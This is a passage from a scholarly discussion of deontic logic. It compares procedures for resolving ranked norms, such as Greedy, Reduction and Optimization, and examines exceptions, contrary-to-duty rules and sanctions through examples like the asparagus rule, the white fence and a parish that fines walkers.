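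Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2015), in *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic*, had already proved a match similar to the one for Greedy, but for Brewka's prioritised default logic, a logic of ranked rules that hold by default. They wanted the reasons for accepting a conclusion to be visible, which would also suit a normative agent that has to explain a verdict. The logic allows more complicated arguments than single chains, so their way of comparing arguments has to reflect when each rule becomes applicable.

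The theorems apply only to complete rankings, so they do not yet cover legal systems with tied or unranked norms. When norms are tied, Greedy and the weakest link principle can give different results. Suppose that, given a, one norm of rank 1 requires b and another requires c. Two norms of rank 2, the higher rank, require ¬c if b holds and ¬b if c holds. Greedy returns {b, ¬c} or {c, ¬b}. The weakest link principle also allows {b, c}, which violates both rank 2 norms.

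The theorems also do not show which procedure is right, and Liao and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They leave out permissions too, but this is less of a problem for Boella and van der Torre, who have already turned permissions into goals.

### Exceptions and responses to violations

Whether O'Reilly should avoid turning on the heat may depend on what the Colonel meant. If the Colonel's order is an exception to the Major's, then an open window in a heated room does not violate the Major's order, and O'Reilly has no reason to avoid turning on the heat. If the two orders are independent demands, he does have a reason.

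Xavier Parent, in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, discusses Horty's example of a rule against eating with your fingers and a rule that you should do so if you are served asparagus. Many older logics rank possible worlds from better to worse and treat an act as obligatory if it happens in all the best ones. In those logics, the two rules together imply that you ought not to be served asparagus. Neither rule forbids being served it, but eating it with your fingers counts as a breach of the general rule, even though it is an exception. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception".

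In his own semantics, an obligation does not count as violated in a world where a more specific obligation overrides it and the agent complies with the more specific one. So eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as eating something else with a fork.

The result for the order puzzle depends on how the Major's order is worded. If winter is part of the background, the Major's order has no condition, so the Colonel's order is more specific and overrides it. The best outcome is to have the heat on and the window open, as in Reduction. If "winter" stays in the Major's condition, "the heat is on" does not logically imply that condition, so neither order is more specific. The semantics then leaves three outcomes equally eligible, one for each officer whom O'Reilly might disobey. Parent says two extensions still need to be worked out, a priority relation among obligations and permission as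 exception.

A norm can also depend on the violation of another norm. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) uses a familiar example with three rules. A house ought not to have a fence. If there is a fence, it ought to be white. If the owner has a dog, there ought to be a white fence. The rule about dogs is an exception to the ban, so a dog owner with a white fence has done nothing wrong. The rule about color limits the damage when an owner has already broken the ban, which still stands.

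Specificity alone would not distinguish these two rules, since each has an extra condition and a demand that contradicts the ban. Parent therefore also requires that someone could still comply with the general norm when the special condition holds. Only the rule about dogs passes this test, because a dog owner can comply with the ban by not having a fence, whereas someone who has a fence cannot comply.

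For each norm, Piazza and Sabatini record which conditions must hold and which must be absent for it to apply. In the dog example, they list the dog among the conditions that block the ban. This works without a ranking, but somebody again has to write each exception into the weaker norm.

### From violation to sanction

Sanctions depend on other norms by design. In another of Piazza and Sabatini's examples, one ought not to double-park, and anyone who double-parks while under that obligation ought to pay a fine. The condition of the second norm includes the first obligation, so if an exception cancels the ban on double-parking, the obligation to pay the fine no longer arises.

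Elsewhere in the paper, Piazza and Sabatini require obligations to be consistent with the facts, but they omit that requirement here. If they kept it, nobody would ever owe the fine, because the obligation not to double-park would disappear as soon as someone double-parked. Boella and van der Torre avoid this problem by making the sanction depend on V.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) likewise includes "higher-order norms", which govern when other obligations apply, and points out that constrained input/output logic cannot express them. It also lets a norm depend on what an agent believes, so a fine could depend on whether the authority believes the driver double-parked. This is closer to how fines work in practice.

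In Piazza and Sabatini's example, the dependence runs only from the obligation to the fine. In the model with a normative agent, it can also run from the fine to the obligation, because the agent decides on V and can foresee V's consequences.

### A sanction that changes the verdict

In this invented example, a parish bans people from entering fenced fields and has issued no permissions. Collecting fines has become so expensive that imposing no sanctions (g5) is now a goal of the parish, not just a desire. The parish still has the goals of counting entry as a violation (g2) and of sanctioning whatever it counts as one (g4). Its desire that there be no violations (g3) ranks below all of these goals.

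A walker climbs into a fenced field far from any river. The parish can fulfil any two of its three goals but not all three. Suppose it ranks g4 highest, then g5, then g2. It puts g4 first because it thinks unpunished violations make the law look foolish. This case has the same structure as the order puzzle, with the verdict replacing the heat and the sanction replacing the open window.

The outcomes for all possible rankings are as follows.

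| Ranking | Greedy | Reduction | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| g4 > g5 > g2 | V, no sanction | V, sanction | not V, no sanction |
| g5 > g4 > g2 | V, no sanction | V, no sanction | not V, no sanction |
| g4 lowest | V, no sanction | V, no sanction | V, no sanction |
| g5 lowest | V, sanction | V, sanction | V, sanction |

The procedures disagree only when g2 ranks lowest. Optimization and the three-step procedure then have the parish avoid the sanction by not counting the entry as a violation. The 2003 comparison of unfulfilled goals gives the same result, because leaving g2 unfulfilled matters least. The walker is not sanctioned, although he has no permission and nobody doubts that he entered the field.

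This is acceptable as a description of how an authority might behave. Juries have sometimes acquitted people they believed were guilty, because the punishment seemed too harsh. If an authority must punish whatever it condemns and strongly wants to avoid punishing, it has a reason not to condemn.

It is much less acceptable as an account of what the walker was obliged to do. Under the 2005 definition, clause 2 of the obligation fails once the parish becomes reluctant to collect fines. Nobody in the parish is then obliged to stay out of fenced fields, even though the parish ranks punishing violations above everything else. The walker has no strong permission either, because "not V" comes only from the desire g3.

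The reasoning also resembles the fallacy of the prohibited exception. A rule against sanctioning people and a rule that violators should be sanctioned can naturally be read as a general rule and its exception. On that reading, fining the walker does not conflict with g5, and the parish has no reason to avoid the verdict. The reading does not fit a parish that wants to spare even violators, but it fits the ordinary restraint in clause 5. In that ordinary case, the verdict stands under Boella and van der Torre's definitions, because they require only a desire not to sanction, and a desire cannot outrank g2.

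One remedy would be to settle V first, using only the rules about V, and then decide on the sanction. In this example, the parish would always count the entry as a violation, but would impose a fine only if g4 outranked g5. Reduction gives the same results.

But this remedy would rule out other cases the model should cover. The provider that let a user download a file did so to avoid the community's condemnation, which, like the parish's sanction, is a consequence of V. If consequences could not affect the verdict, no higher authority could influence the provider in this way.

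A better remedy is to separate the obligation from the decision to count an act as a violation, as the 2003 version does for permissions. The parish's ban then remains in force as long as the parish has g2, even if another goal overrides g2, and the walker breaks the ban by entering. The parish's dislike of fines explains only why it does not count his entry as a violation.
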